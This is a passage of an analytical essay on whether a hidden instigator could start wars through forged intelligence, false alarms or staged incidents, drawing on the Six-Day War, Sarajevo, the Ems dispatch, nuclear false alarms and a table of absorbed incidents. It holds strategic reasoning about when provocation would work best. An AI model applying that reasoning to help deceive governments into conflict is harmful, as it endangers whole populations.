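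Reiter gave two main reasons for this rarity. A state that attacks first suffers politically because it looks like the aggressor, and leaders who see that a crisis could end in preemption often try to calm it. Israel, for example, decided not to attack Egypt first in October 1973. According to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, the political disadvantages of doing so outweighed considerable military advantages. Betts adds that governments can rarely tell whether a rival is mobilizing to attack or as a precaution.

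An instigator who faked signs of an attack would have to overcome all of these obstacles. A forged attack plan might frighten a government and, if published, reduce the political damage it would suffer for striking first. But publishing the plan would also give the accused government a chance to show that it was forged.

China's intervention in Korea shows that a preemptive war can be deliberate and still rest on a mistake. Chinese leaders feared that American forces would move against China once they reached the Yalu River, on the Korean border. Betts thinks they almost certainly would not have. The fear arose without outside deception. Lebow traces it to a lesson about Korea that Chinese elites had held since the Ming dynasty, and doubts that any communist leadership would have stayed out of the war.

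Reiter's count also doesn't measure how often fear of an attack leads a government to strike first. Estimating that would require knowing how many governments expected an attack and waited. Three wars out of 67 could mean that governments seldom fear an attack, or that they often do but usually hold back.

### Lindley's 79 wars

Lindley used a mechanical rule to count preemptive and preventive wars together. The catalogue of militarized disputes classes some states as revisionist, meaning they sought to overturn the existing state of affairs, and he treated all others as status quo states. He counted wars in which a status quo state attacked a revisionist one, reasoning that the attacker had probably not wanted war but felt compelled to strike first.

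| Attacker | Defender | Number of wars | Preemptive or preventive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisionist | Status quo | 53 | No |
| Status quo | Revisionist | 15 | Almost certainly |
| Revisionist | Revisionist | 9 | Possibly |
| Status quo | Status quo | 2 | Probably |

The 15 clearest cases make up 19 per cent of the wars. Adding the 11 uncertain ones gives 26 wars, or 33 per cent. Lindley's best estimate, based on the attackers' relative power, is 29 per cent. In the clearest cases, the attacker had on average 45 per cent of the two sides' combined power, measured by population, industry and armed forces. Revisionists that attacked status quo states had 70 per cent. When Lindley adds the uncertain wars, the average for the clearest cases rises only to 48 per cent, so he infers that about eight of the 11 were also preemptive or preventive.

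This inference is weak, because a state can attack a stronger rival for other reasons, such as overconfidence or a promise of help. The coding rule also produces odd results, such as classifying the Vietnam War as preemptive or preventive because the United States attacked and North Vietnam was the revisionist. Lindley left such cases unchanged to avoid being accused of adjusting the data, and assumed that errors in the two directions would roughly cancel.

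Lindley's figures do not contradict Reiter's. The catalogues do not record how soon the attacker expected to be attacked, so Lindley could not separate preemptive from preventive wars. If Reiter is right that preemptive wars are very rare, most of Lindley's cases must be preventive. That would fit the view of Jack Levy, a leading scholar of preventive war, that prevention is much more common than preemption. Levy treats prevention as a motive that can operate alongside others, not as a separate type of war. A preventive motive is therefore easy to find in the record, but it is hard to say how many wars depended on it.

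### Windows of opportunity

A window of opportunity is a period in which a state has a military advantage that it expects to lose. Counts of wars cannot show how often states attack during such periods, because they leave out the states that had an advantage and did not attack. Lebow (1984) concluded in *Windows of Opportunity* that states usually do not attack during these periods. Germany, for instance, did not attack France in 1905, when a lost war against Japan and a revolution had crippled France's ally Russia.

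The United States had a larger window for preventive war after 1945, when it was the only state with nuclear weapons, and it kept a large lead for years after that monopoly ended. Betts records that the secretary of the navy, a senator and a general were among those who promoted attacking the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, and that officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities in the 1960s. None of these proposals got very far. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Department of Defense, identifies a strong moral aversion to starting wars as probably the most important reason the United States did not exploit its monopoly. Waiting also turned out well, since Stalin died in 1953 and China had become a tacit partner against the Soviet Union by the early 1970s.

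Great powers deciding whether to attack other great powers are a small and unusual group, and weaker rivals might be easier to tempt. But if governments so often chose not to attack when they had a real advantage and understood it, an instigator could not expect much from merely persuading a government that it had one.

### The argument over accidental war

The historian Blainey examined nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth and had difficulty finding an accidental one. In *The Myth of Accidental Wars* (2024), Pottinger and Turpin use his work to argue that a military mishap can give a government a pretext for war but does not cause one. They want to persuade Washington and Taipei to worry less about provoking Beijing, but scholars with different aims have reached similar conclusions. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found little support for the idea that the leaders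 of 1914 lost control of events. In *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), Erik Lin-Greenberg writes that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and that rivals often find ways to step back even after an attack has crossed a declared red line.

Lin-Greenberg's examples include Iran's missile and drone attack on Israel in April 2024, which did not start a full-scale war. Israel and the United States have since attacked Iran, in 2025 and again in 2026. These attacks were deliberate, which fits his argument about how wars begin, but they also show that restraint after one incident may not last.

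The disagreement is partly about definitions. In an accidental war, a malfunction, a false alarm or an unauthorized act causes the fighting. In an inadvertent war, governments act deliberately but neither want nor expect the war that results. Blainey's argument is strongest against accidental wars. One of his rare modern examples of unauthorized action is the Japanese army's seizure of Mukden, in Manchuria, in 1931 without permission from Tokyo, and even there the officers acted deliberately.

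Critics usually cite inadvertent wars. In May 1754, Virginians under George Washington attacked a French party in the Ohio Valley. Neither Britain nor France wanted a general war over the territory, but both sent reinforcements, the British navy seized French ships in 1755, and Britain declared war in 1756. In late 1961, India began setting up small military posts on land China also claimed, believing China would not remove them by force. China attacked in October 1962. China's leaders had decided to fight, so the war was inadvertent only for India. In both cases, a local move led to war only after a government had made further choices, over two years in the Ohio Valley and several months in the Himalayas.

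### The Six-Day War

The 1967 war is the most useful case for studying instigation, because it began after a third party passed on a false report. That spring, Israel and Syria were clashing along their border, and Syria was publicly criticizing Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, for not defending other Arab states. In mid-May, Soviet officials told Egypt that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria. Nasser sent his army into the Sinai desert, towards the Israeli border. Egypt's chief of staff went to Syria to check the report and found no sign of the Israeli troops, but the Egyptian army stayed in Sinai.

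In 1967, a United Nations force stood between Egypt and Israel. Egypt first asked for only part of it to leave. *Inadvertent War* (Scheideler, 2013), a student essay that draws on a study by the political scientist Janice Stein, describes what followed this request. The UN secretary-general, U Thant, made Egypt's president, Nasser, choose immediately between keeping the whole force and losing it, and Nasser told it to go. Israel called up its reserves but tried to assure Egypt that its aims were limited. On 22 May, Nasser announced that he was closing the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships, which Israel had long said would be a cause for war. Jordan joined Egypt in a defence pact a week later. On 5 June, Israel attacked and destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground.

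Israel's cabinet chose to attack, and no malfunction or unauthorized act forced the decision, so the war was not accidental. It was arguably inadvertent for Egypt. In Stein's account, Nasser wanted to deter Israel and recover his standing in the Arab world, and pressure from his allies and his own public led him to escalate. But he knew of Israel's warning about the strait, so he at least accepted some risk of war.

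Most scholars call Israel's attack in June 1967 preemptive. RAND treats it as the archetype, and Betts, who considers it the only clearly justified case, thinks the circumstantial evidence of an Arab attack was as good as such evidence ever gets. But Menachem Begin, a minister in the cabinet that made the decision, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was about to attack. Israel also had a reason to fight soon even if no attack was imminent. Betts points out that it needed its reservists to match the Arab armies, but could not keep them out of their civilian jobs for long without risking economic collapse. This motive is closer to prevention, although Israel expected to lose strength within weeks rather than years.

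The Soviet report makes 1967 look partly like a catalytic war. Most historians doubt that Moscow wanted a war, though a few argue that it did. Scheideler, following Stein, thinks the Soviet Union was pursuing its own aims and did not realize how dangerous the report was. The war was therefore not a successful instigation, but it does support Kahn's argument that a lie may need to be believed only until the first visible reaction. Egypt was able to disprove the report within days, but by then its army was moving and Israel had good reason to be alarmed.

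The lie also depended heavily on circumstances. The report came from Egypt's main arms supplier, which Nasser had reason to trust, and recent clashes made it plausible. Nasser was already under pressure to act. Even then, war came only after the UN force had left and Nasser had closed the strait, and the report had required neither step. A hidden outsider would have lacked the Soviet Union's access to Nasser and would have found U Thant's answer very hard to predict.

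### Taiwan and a "war of chance"

Joel Wuthnow, a researcher at the US National Defense University, argues that an accidental clash is now the most likely route to war over Taiwan. StratNews Global's *The Greatest Danger in the Taiwan Strait* summarizes his scenario. A Chinese fighter flies too close to Taiwan, ignores warnings, and is shot down. China bombs Taiwan's air defences. The United States, unsure whether an invasion is coming, mobilizes its forces, and China does the same.

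Wuthnow gives three reasons to take this seriously: the two militaries often encounter each other, leaders on each side would suffer politically for backing down, and allies could turn a small clash into a large one. Contact has increased. Chinese jets crossed the centre line of the strait 248 times in January 2025, more than three times as often as a year earlier.

The scenario is conceivable, but governments decide every step after the loss of the aircraft, so Blainey could accept all of it and still deny that the war was accidental. Wuthnow's historical examples include the first shots of the American Revolution and the 1856 arrest of a ship's crew in Canton, which preceded the Second Opium War. They do little to show that such wars are likely, because every incident on his list preceded a war, which is the bias that Blattman described. Pottinger and Turpin make the opposite mistake. They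 cite the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a collision between Chinese and American aircraft in 2001, neither of which led to war, and infer that similar incidents would be equally unlikely to cause one today.

### Nuclear false alarms

Blainey's record is least informative about nuclear war, because most of the wars he studied took place when armies needed days or weeks to move. On 26 September 1983, sunlight on high clouds apparently triggered a Soviet satellite warning that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a false alarm. In the United States, a training programme produced a false warning of a Soviet attack in 1979, and a faulty computer chip produced another in 1980. In 1995, Russian radar operators briefly took a Norwegian research rocket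 for a possible missile.

None of these alarms led to a launch, but four cases are too few to show that the danger is small. If each had carried a one-in-five chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 41 per cent chance of escaping all four. The real danger was probably much lower, since more senior people would have had to believe the warning and order an attack. Petrov's reasoning also shows that an officer may doubt a warning that does not look like the attack he expects. An instigator who knew what officers expected could try to imitate it, but would usually have to deceive several independent warning systems at once.

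False alarms may be more dangerous once a conventional war has begun. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) models a conventional war between two nuclear powers in which a false warning, a misread map or an attack on the enemy's command system could lead to a nuclear exchange that neither government intended. Evenly matched sides tend to fight for longer, which gives such accidents more time to occur. In the model, the chance of a nuclear exchange is the rate of these accidents multiplied by the expected length of the war.

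With an accident rate of 0.1 a year and one choice of the model's other numbers, an evenly matched war lasts about three months on average, so the nuclear risk is 2.4 per cent. If one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the war lasts about a month and the risk falls to 0.9 per cent. Even risks this small can keep the peace. In the evenly matched case, a challenger that ignored all other losses from fighting would still not start the war if it stood to lose more than 20 times the value of the prize in a nuclear exchange. Schram also suggests that governments can become more forceful because they want to keep a conflict short, as the Soviet Union did when it crushed the Hungarian revolution in 1956.

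In this model, the challenger decides to start the dispute and the defender decides to fight. Only the nuclear escalation is unintended. The model therefore gives no reason to think that an instigator could start a war between two nuclear powers with a false alarm, but it does suggest that false alarms would be more dangerous during a war that had begun for another reason.

### Deliberate wars based on false beliefs

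There is reasonably good historical evidence that wars are rarely unintended, at least if this refers to the decision to fight rather than to everything that follows. Writers on accidental war often conflate this with the claim that wars are rarely based on false beliefs, which is wrong. Blainey held both that wars are deliberate and that misplaced optimism regularly precedes them. Pottinger and Turpin cite Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an example of such optimism, since some Russian battalions carried only a few days' rations.

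Lebow finds miscalculation in nearly three quarters of the 88 uses of force he studied. Leaders misjudged the strength, resolve or intentions of their opponents, and sometimes of their own side, or wrongly assumed that force would achieve their political aims. In his earlier study of wars since 1648, initiators won only about half of their wars and achieved their political goals in about a quarter.

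These figures probably overstate how often leaders made avoidable mistakes, since miscalculations are easier to see after a war has gone badly. Lindley reports that initiators won 73 per cent of their wars in the nineteenth century but only 33 per cent after 1945, and treats a failure to win as a sign of miscalculation. But a state that correctly estimates a 60 per cent chance of victory will still fail to win four times in ten. Lebow looks only at cases in which a state used force. He accepts that miscalculation can also prevent war, for example when a government overestimates its rival, so his figure does not show how much false beliefs raise the overall risk of war.

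The source of these false beliefs matters more to an instigator than their number. Rationalist models such as Fearon's emphasize information that governments lack, but Lebow argues that leaders often had the information and ignored it because they wanted to believe that force would succeed. He therefore doubts that better decision-making procedures would prevent many of these wars, and thinks it more important to challenge policymakers' unspoken assumptions. Such leaders might accept a forgery that confirmed their hopes without checking it carefully, but many of them would have gone to war without it. They could also ignore a forgery that contradicted their hopes, just as they ignored accurate information.

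## Case studies of triggers and underlying causes

Leaders who would have gone to war without a particular forgery might also have done so without the incident that preceded the fighting. Scholars debate whether another trigger would have led to war if the actual one had not occurred. Goertz and Levy (2005), in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, a collection of essays on the First World War and the end of the Cold War, examine what such counterfactual claims involve. Calling the Sarajevo assassination necessary for the First World War means that the war would not have happened without it or, in a weaker version, would have been very unlikely.

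Some scholars treat triggers as interchangeable. In their view, rivalries, fears and shifts in power make war likely, and any of many incidents can then start it. Others think that certain triggers change what leaders want or can do, for example by killing an influential opponent of war or uniting a divided public. If triggers are interchangeable, an instigator could use almost any provocation in a dispute where war is already likely, but the war would probably come anyway. If they are not, a provocation could make a large difference, but only if it had the right effect on the right people.

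### The Sarajevo assassination

On 28 June 1914, Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife. An accomplice had tried to kill them earlier that day and missed. Princip got his chance because the procession took a wrong turn and the archduke's car stopped in front of him. Austria sent Serbia an ultimatum whose terms the political scientist Miller summarizes as a near-total surrender of sovereignty. Serbia hedged about letting Austrian officials police its territory, and Austria declared war.

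In his chapter for Goertz and Levy, Lebow argues that three largely independent developments had to coincide for the 1914 crisis to become a general war. Germany feared that it would soon be unable to defeat France and Russia one at a time. Austria was losing ground in the Balkans, and influential people in Vienna had begun to see war with Serbia as a solution. Russia had lost a war to Japan, faced a revolutionary movement and had given way over Bosnia in 1909, so its leaders were afraid to give way again. Lebow compares this to a house fire that needs an unattended candle, a draughty window and a dead smoke-alarm battery. He thinks that if the changes of outlook in Vienna and Berlin had come even two years apart, Austria would have been less intent on destroying Serbia or Germany less willing to encourage Austria.

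Lebow also argues that few other events could have replaced the assassination, because it met political and psychological conditions that Austrian and German leaders needed before they would risk war. For example, Austria's chief of staff, Conrad von Hötzendorf, had repeatedly urged war on Serbia before 1914, and Franz Ferdinand had been one of his main opponents. The killing gave Vienna a grievance and removed a powerful man who would have argued against acting on it. Unlike a skirmish on the Serbian border, it also enraged the German emperor, who had been the archduke's friend.

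Lebow thinks the danger of war might have passed without a triggering event. By 1916 or 1917, Russia's larger army and better railways would have forced Germany to give up its plan to attack France and Russia in turn, and German leaders would have had to be more cautious.

William Thompson, writing in 2003 and again in the same collection, agrees that several processes had to interact, but he locates them in rivalries between states. Several rivalries had become ripe at the same time around 1914, so a clash in one could set off the others. Thompson borrows the term "system accident" from Charles Perrow's work on complex systems, whose parts interact in ways nobody can predict. On this account, some incident like the assassination was likely sooner or later, though no one could have predicted which. The assassination also grew out of one of these rivalries, since Serbian officers had helped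 to arm the assassins.

Levy accepts most of Lebow's analysis but not his scenario of a peaceful 1917. He argues that German leaders, who could see their military advantage disappearing, would have found another opportunity for a preventive war while they could still win one. German political leaders had always refused their generals' recommendations for preventive war, which went back decades, but Levy argues that the pressure grew as Germany approached the point where it could no longer be confident of victory. He thinks this is probably the most important reason why a general war broke out in 1914 and not in the crises of 1905, 1908, 1911 or 1912–13.

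The earlier Balkan crises are consistent with both views. Austria's annexation of Bosnia in 1908 and the Balkan Wars of 1912–13 involved much the same governments and quarrels as the crisis of 1914, so a Balkan crisis was not enough by itself to start a general war. Levy can say that Germany was not yet desperate, and Lebow can say that no earlier crisis had the effects of the assassination. Because the conditions and the triggers both changed between 1908 and 1914, the comparison cannot separate their effects. The crises also changed the conditions. The annexation ended a decade of cooperation between Austria and Russia and left Russia less willing to back down. An instigator who had engineered the annexation to start a war would have failed in 1909 but contributed to a much larger war five years later.

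Levy's argument is more convincing about Germany than about Austria. Germany's leaders may well have wanted to fight before 1917, but they also needed Austria to fight beside them and wanted Russia to look like the aggressor. Few pretexts would have met both conditions, so another trigger in the next two or three years was possible but far from certain.

### What makes a counterfactual testable

Lebow restricts himself to "minimal rewrites", small changes to history that require nothing implausible. A procession keeping to its planned route is a good example, because most do. A claim about such a change also needs a mechanism and a time limit, and it must allow for other events that might have replaced the trigger. The historian F. H. Hinsley maintained that some other crisis would have led to a great war "at no distant date". No number of peaceful years could clearly refute this, because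 Hinsley did not say how many he meant. Levy's version is better because Levy identifies who would have looked for a new pretext and roughly by when, so historians can check German records for signs that leaders were doing so.

Historians can also test Lebow's claim. If triggers were interchangeable, Austrian leaders should have reacted to earlier Serbian provocations much as they did in 1914, unless something else had changed. The ideal test would be a second crisis with the same rivalries, fears and military plans but a different trigger. Levy recommends a similar comparison to test the claim that poor crisis management caused the war, using crises that ended peacefully despite equally incompatible aims and equally tight constraints. No crisis matches 1914 closely enough for such a comparison to be decisive.

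Counterfactuals become much less reliable further from the event. In *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!*, Lebow imagines two histories in which the archduke survives, one better than the real twentieth century and one worse (reviewed in The Washington Times, 2014). If the same small change could lead to either, historians can say something useful about August 1914 without the assassination but very little about 1950.

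Even if the assassination was necessary for war in 1914, it was not sufficient. Levy argues that the general war also required German leaders to expect British neutrality at first, Germany to support Austria, Russia to intervene, and Russia to mobilize. An instigator who had arranged the killing would have been relying on all four steps. If each had a hypothetical 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all four would have followed only 41 per cent of the time.

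### The Ems dispatch

The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 is a stronger case of deliberate provocation, because Bismarck, who provoked it, seems to have got the reaction he wanted. After Spain's 1868 revolution, the new government offered the crown to Leopold of Hohenzollern, a relative of the king of Prussia. France objected, and in July 1870 Leopold gave up his candidacy. The French ambassador, Benedetti, then asked King Wilhelm, at the spa town of Ems, to promise never again to consent to a Hohenzollern candidate, and the king refused.

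A report of the conversation reached Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's minister-president, on 13 July, while he was dining with the war minister and the chief of staff. He shortened it so that the refusal looked like a snub and released it to the press. According to German History in Documents and Images, the shorter text was for Prussia's envoys in the other German states and, more importantly, for the public. France declared war on 19 July. In *Bismarck remembers the evening the Ems Dispatch was edited*, an extract from his memoirs, Bismarck insists that he cut words without adding or altering any. His editors warn readers not to take the memoirs at face value.

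Miller emphasizes that the Spanish throne was indivisible, which may explain why the crisis began but not why it ended in war. Leopold had withdrawn his candidacy before Bismarck edited the telegram, so France already had what it had originally demanded.

*On Provocation* (Hall 2017) offers a better explanation. Hall defines a provocation as an act that officials see as an intentional and wrongful challenge to their values or goals, and that leads to an outraged and rash response. The outrage can be personal (a leader is furious), performative (a leader displays fury because others expect it) or popular (the public is furious). Hall argues that these forms can reinforce each other and that people with ulterior motives can amplify them. All create strong but temporary pressure to retaliate. Only six days passed between the edited telegram and the declaration of war, so French leaders had to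 decide while the pressure was at its height.

Hall's definition also shows why it mattered who published the telegram. Benedetti had been at Ems and could tell his government what had happened, so France did not depend on Bismarck's version. But the Prussian government's decision to publish a humiliating account was itself an insult, which Benedetti could not undo by correcting the facts. If an unknown outsider had published the same words, Prussia could have disowned them and offered a friendlier account.

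Bismarck had other advantages that an outsider would lack. As head of the Prussian government, he could reply officially to a real French demand, so he did not have to invent an incident. He had dealt with Napoleon III's government for years, and he recalls expecting the edited telegram to affect the French like a red rag waved at a bull. He also writes that before editing it he asked the chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, whether the army was ready, and Moltke saw no benefit in delaying a war. Above all, Bismarck was willing to fight and his own government would accept a war, so he needed to provoke only the French government.

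Bismarck's edited telegram also encouraged the other German states to join the war by making Prussia look like the victim of French aggression. Prussia already had a secret military alliance with its southern neighbours, according to Forces News' *The War Started By A Telegram*, so the telegram gave them a reason to honour an existing promise.

Even with these advantages, Bismarck may not have been following a long-term plan. In old age he boasted that he had planned the war as the climax of German unification, but many historians doubt it, and some think he was trapped partly by his own tactical mistakes. Many people had expected a war between France and Prussia since Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, but Leopold's withdrawal offered a way out, at least for a time. The telegram therefore affected a dispute that was close to war but might have ended peacefully that summer.

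RAND's *Thinking in (Napoleonic) Times* (2020) presents Bismarck's edited telegram as a warning for today's great powers. The episode is good evidence that a government can goad a rival into attacking, but much weaker evidence that a third party could, because Bismarck was acting for one of the two rivals.

### Why chance may matter more in war

Bendor and Shapiro (2018), in *Historical Contingencies in the Evolution of States and Their Militaries*, argue that chance events matter more in war and the international system than in other fields of policy. One reason is that there are few players. If chance raises or lowers the performance of each school in a country by about 10 points, these effects largely cancel out across 10,000 schools, and the average typically moves by only 0.1 points. With only two states, the average would move by about 7 points.

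Bendor and Shapiro's second reason is that armies are tightly integrated, so a small shock to one part can affect the whole. In September 1862, for example, during the American Civil War, Union soldiers found a lost copy of Robert E. Lee's orders, and their commander learned from it that Lee had divided his army. Their third reason is that there is no world government to contain the effects of such shocks.

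This argument supports Lebow's view that a wrong turn in Sarajevo could have had enormous consequences, though Bendor and Shapiro are writing about how states and armies develop over time, including during wars, and not only about how wars begin. If small events can have large effects, an outsider with few resources might change the course of a crisis but would find it harder to predict the direction. For instance, a shot that killed a leading supporter of war might have made peace more likely.

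### Where an added trigger would matter

One way to model the disagreement between Lebow and Levy is to ask how many suitable triggers will occur before the danger passes and how likely each is to lead to war. Suppose triggers occur at random, with an average of n, and each leads to war with probability q. The risk of war without an instigator is then 1 − e^(−nq), and one added trigger raises it by q × e^(−nq). The table shows three invented cases.

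| Dispute | Expected triggers (n) | Chance that each leads to war (q) | Risk of war without an instigator | Risk with one added trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not ripe | 3 | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| Ripe, but might pass | 0.5 | 50% | 22% | 61% |
| Ripe, with frequent triggers | 6 | 50% | 95% | 98% |

An added trigger achieves little in a dispute that is not ripe, because governments will probably absorb it. It is almost unnecessary in a ripe dispute with frequent triggers, although it might start the war sooner. An instigator would have the most influence over a ripe dispute that may soon become less dangerous, especially if suitable triggers are rare. Lebow and Levy would both call the 1914 dispute ripe. Lebow thinks suitable triggers were so rare that the danger could have passed, while Levy thinks German leaders would have created one themselves.

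The calculation assumes that the instigator can produce a suitable trigger. In 1914, this would have required knowing that the archduke was restraining Vienna and that Germany would support an Austrian attack. The instigator would also have had to recognize a period of danger that lasted about two years by Lebow's estimate. Historians have had both governments' private papers for decades and still disagree about whether that period was about to end.

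## Case reports of deadly incidents that did not lead to war

Many deadly incidents have not led to war, so an instigator who arranges one may not succeed in starting a war. An absorbed incident is a deadly or gravely provocative event between rivals that does not lead to war. The table lists fourteen, including two attacks on American ships by countries that were not American rivals.

| Date | Incident | Deaths | First attribution | Response |
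|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1962 | Soviet missile shoots down an American U-2 over Cuba | 1 | Soviet missile site | None; settlement the next day |
| June 1967 | Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attack the USS Liberty | 34 | Unknown until Israel admits it | US aircraft launched, then recalled; protest |
| April 1969 | North Korean fighters shoot down an American EC-121 | 31 | North Korea, which claims it | US naval force sent; flights resume with escorts |
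| September 1983 | Soviet fighter shoots down Korean Air Lines flight 007 | 269 | Soviet Union, which at first denies it | Condemnation; temporary bans on Soviet flights |
| May 1987 | Iraqi jet hits the USS Stark | 37 | Iraq, which calls it an error | US accepts an apology and compensation |
| March 2010 | Torpedo sinks the South Korean ship Cheonan | 46 | None; investigators blame North Korea in May | South Korea cuts most trade |
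| November 2015 | Turkey shoots down a Russian Su-24 | 2 | Turkey, which claims it | Russian economic sanctions |
| June 2020 | Indian and Chinese soldiers fight at Galwan | At least 24 | Each side blames the other | Reinforcements, then talks |
| March 2022 | Indian missile lands in Pakistan | 0 | India, which calls it an accident | Pakistan protests and asks for a joint inquiry |
| November 2022 | Missile falls on Przewodów, Poland | 2 | Russia, wrongly, in early reports | Investigation and allied consultations |
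| January 2024 | Drone hits an American base in Jordan | 3 | Militia backed by Iran | US strikes in Iraq and Syria, but not Iran |
| September 2025 | Russian drones enter Poland | 0 | Russia | Allied jets shoot some down |
| January 2026 | Cambodian fire injures a Thai soldier | 0 | Cambodia, which calls it an accident | Thailand protests and demands an apology |
| May 2026 | Russian drone hits a block of flats in Galați, Romania | 0 | Russia | Romania closes a Russian consulate |

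The number of deaths does not reliably predict the response. The deaths of 269 people on a Korean airliner led to no military action, while three deaths in Jordan led to air strikes on dozens of targets. Only three of the cases (the Liberty, the Cheonan and Przewodów) involved serious early doubt or error about who was responsible, which is the situation an instigator would have to create. In all three, the victims' governments held back until they knew more.

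Some incidents from the autumn of 2026 are too recent to classify. NATO jets shot down a drone over Lithuania in September, according to ABC News' *NATO jets shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026), and Nerozzi's *Russian hybrid attacks ramp up across Europe* (2026) adds that Lithuania found explosives on it. The Jerusalem Post's *South Korean sergeant killed on North Korean border* reports that a sergeant died after landmine explosions on 21 September that wounded three South Korean soldiers. Arab News' *Turkiye says soldier died from fire on Iran border* (2026) reports that gunfire killed a Turkish soldier on the border with Iran in November.

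### Delay and private contact over Cuba

On 23 October 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers agreed that if a missile site in Cuba shot down a U-2 reconnaissance plane, American aircraft would destroy the site. Four days later, a Soviet crew shot one down and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The Joint Chiefs of Staff discussed retaliation that day, according to notes listed in *October 27, 1962*, a document guide from the State Department's Office of the Historian. Kennedy decided to wait rather than order the strike.

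That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and warned him that American forces would fire back if they lost more planes. He also offered to remove American missiles from Turkey within a few months if Moscow kept this part of the deal secret. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba. An account in The Cipher Brief says that the Soviet Union gave way to overwhelming American strategic power. Fear of that power surely mattered, but the secret trade made it easier for Khrushchev to back down.

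The Soviet officers had fired without permission from Moscow. Kennedy did not know this, but he had good reason that day to allow for mistakes. The National Security Archive (2022) describes a series of human errors on 27 October that nearly caused a nuclear war. In one, another American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Kennedy remarked that there is "always some SOB who doesn't get the word". A leader who has just seen his own forces blunder can more easily believe that his rival's forces have too.

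The case shows that a government can abandon a plan for automatic retaliation when the time comes to carry it out. But Kennedy only postponed the decision, and the loss of a second plane would have put him under much greater pressure to attack. Several incidents staged within a few days might therefore do more damage than the same incidents spread over several years.

### Stories that both governments can accept

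On the fourth day of the 1967 war, the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the coast of Sinai, reported that it was under attack. The commander of the US Sixth Fleet declared the attackers hostile before he knew who they were. In orders reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, he sent eight armed attack aircraft with fighter cover to defend the ship. He told the pilots to stay clear of land and expected the first to arrive an hour and a half after take-off.

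Israel then admitted that its forces had attacked the ship by mistake, and the fleet recalled the aircraft. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American planes were flying towards the area only to investigate. Without this message, the Soviet Union could have taken the planes for an American intervention on Israel's side. A history by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, describes both the Israeli admission and Johnson's message.

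Some American officials did not accept Israel's explanation for the attack on the Liberty. In the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Defense Attaché Office in Israel to the White House*, an Israeli officer explains that the ship resembled an Egyptian supply ship, the El Quseir, and that the navy had received reports of shelling from the sea. The American naval attaché replied that the El Quseir was less than half the Liberty's size, and he could not understand how trained officers could have been so inept. But the Jewish Virtual Library's *The USS Liberty Incident* reports that the American ambassador described the Israelis as shocked by what they all called an error. The Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* records that two days after the attack, a senior State Department official told Israel's ambassador that Washington could find "no satisfactory explanation"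 for it.

Nevertheless, the United States took no military action, and Israel later paid compensation. An explanation can therefore help to end an incident even when the victim's government does not fully believe it, as long as neither government gains by challenging it. Washington was much more willing to let the matter rest because Israel was a friend. It might have reacted very differently if the Soviet Union had attacked the ship and called it an error.

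The Liberty case is also an imperfect guide to catalytic war, because the real attacker admitted responsibility within hours and a hidden instigator would not. The explosion at Przewodów is closer in this respect. On 15 November 2022, the press initially reported, citing an American intelligence official, that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Within hours, President Biden said the missile's trajectory made it unlikely that it had come from Russia. The next day, NATO and Poland said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile. Ukraine disputed this, so the correction rested on tracking data rather than a confession. An instigator could not count on misleading NATO for long about a missile in airspace that NATO was already watching, though a cyberattack or a bomb might take much longer to trace.

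On 29 May 2026, a Russian drone from an overnight attack on Ukraine hit the roof of a ten-storey building in Galați, Romania, and injured a woman and a teenage boy. President Nicușor Dan said there was no doubt that Russia was to blame. But General Gheorghe Maxim, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian drone targeting Ukraine goes astray, crashes into apartment building* (2026), said it was not "an attack from Russia against Romania". Distinguishing responsibility from intent let Romania punish Russia without treating the two countries as being at war.

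Romania expelled the Russian consul from Constanța and asked its allies for more anti-drone equipment. According to Defense News' *Romania says Russian drone hit apartment block* (2026), NATO's secretary general promised to defend every inch of allied territory but did not mention triggering the alliance's mutual defence clause. Romania also considered requesting consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty. Straight Arrow News' *Russian drone hits Romania, raising new NATO alarm* notes that such consultations do not oblige members to respond with force. They let a government respond visibly while its allies establish the facts.

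### Limited retaliation between Iran and Israel

On 1 April 2024, an Israeli air strike on Iran's consulate in Damascus killed 16 people, including two Iranian generals. On the night of 13 April, Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, its first direct attack on the country. Iran had repeatedly told the United States through intermediaries that its response would be limited and that it did not want a wider war. Israel and its partners intercepted nearly all of the weapons. Nobody died, though shrapnel critically injured a child.

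Israel retaliated on 19 April by striking an air-defence radar near Isfahan. Iran said the attack had caused no damage, and it did not respond. Each government could tell its public that it had punished the other. Israel had also shown that it could hit a well-defended site without inflicting losses that Iran would have to acknowledge. Lin-Greenberg argues that leaders need this kind of arrangement, and direct or indirect contact, to show restraint without losing face.

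The exchange stayed limited partly because of good air defence and luck, so Iran had less control over the outcome than this sequence might suggest. It fired enough missiles to kill many people, and a single hit on a crowded barracks could have made Israel's limited response politically impossible.

Limited retaliation can also help end a war that has already begun. On 23 June 2025, Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar in response to American strikes on its nuclear sites. According to Mint's *From Trump's 'bad things' warning to Iran to full-blown strikes*, the attack caused no reported casualties, and a ceasefire followed the next day. A year later, after the larger war of 2026 had begun, Iran and Israel exchanged strikes on 7 and 8 June and then both said they had stopped. But their understanding did not keep the United States from striking Iran on 9 June, after the loss of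 an American helicopter, according to *Timeline* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency.
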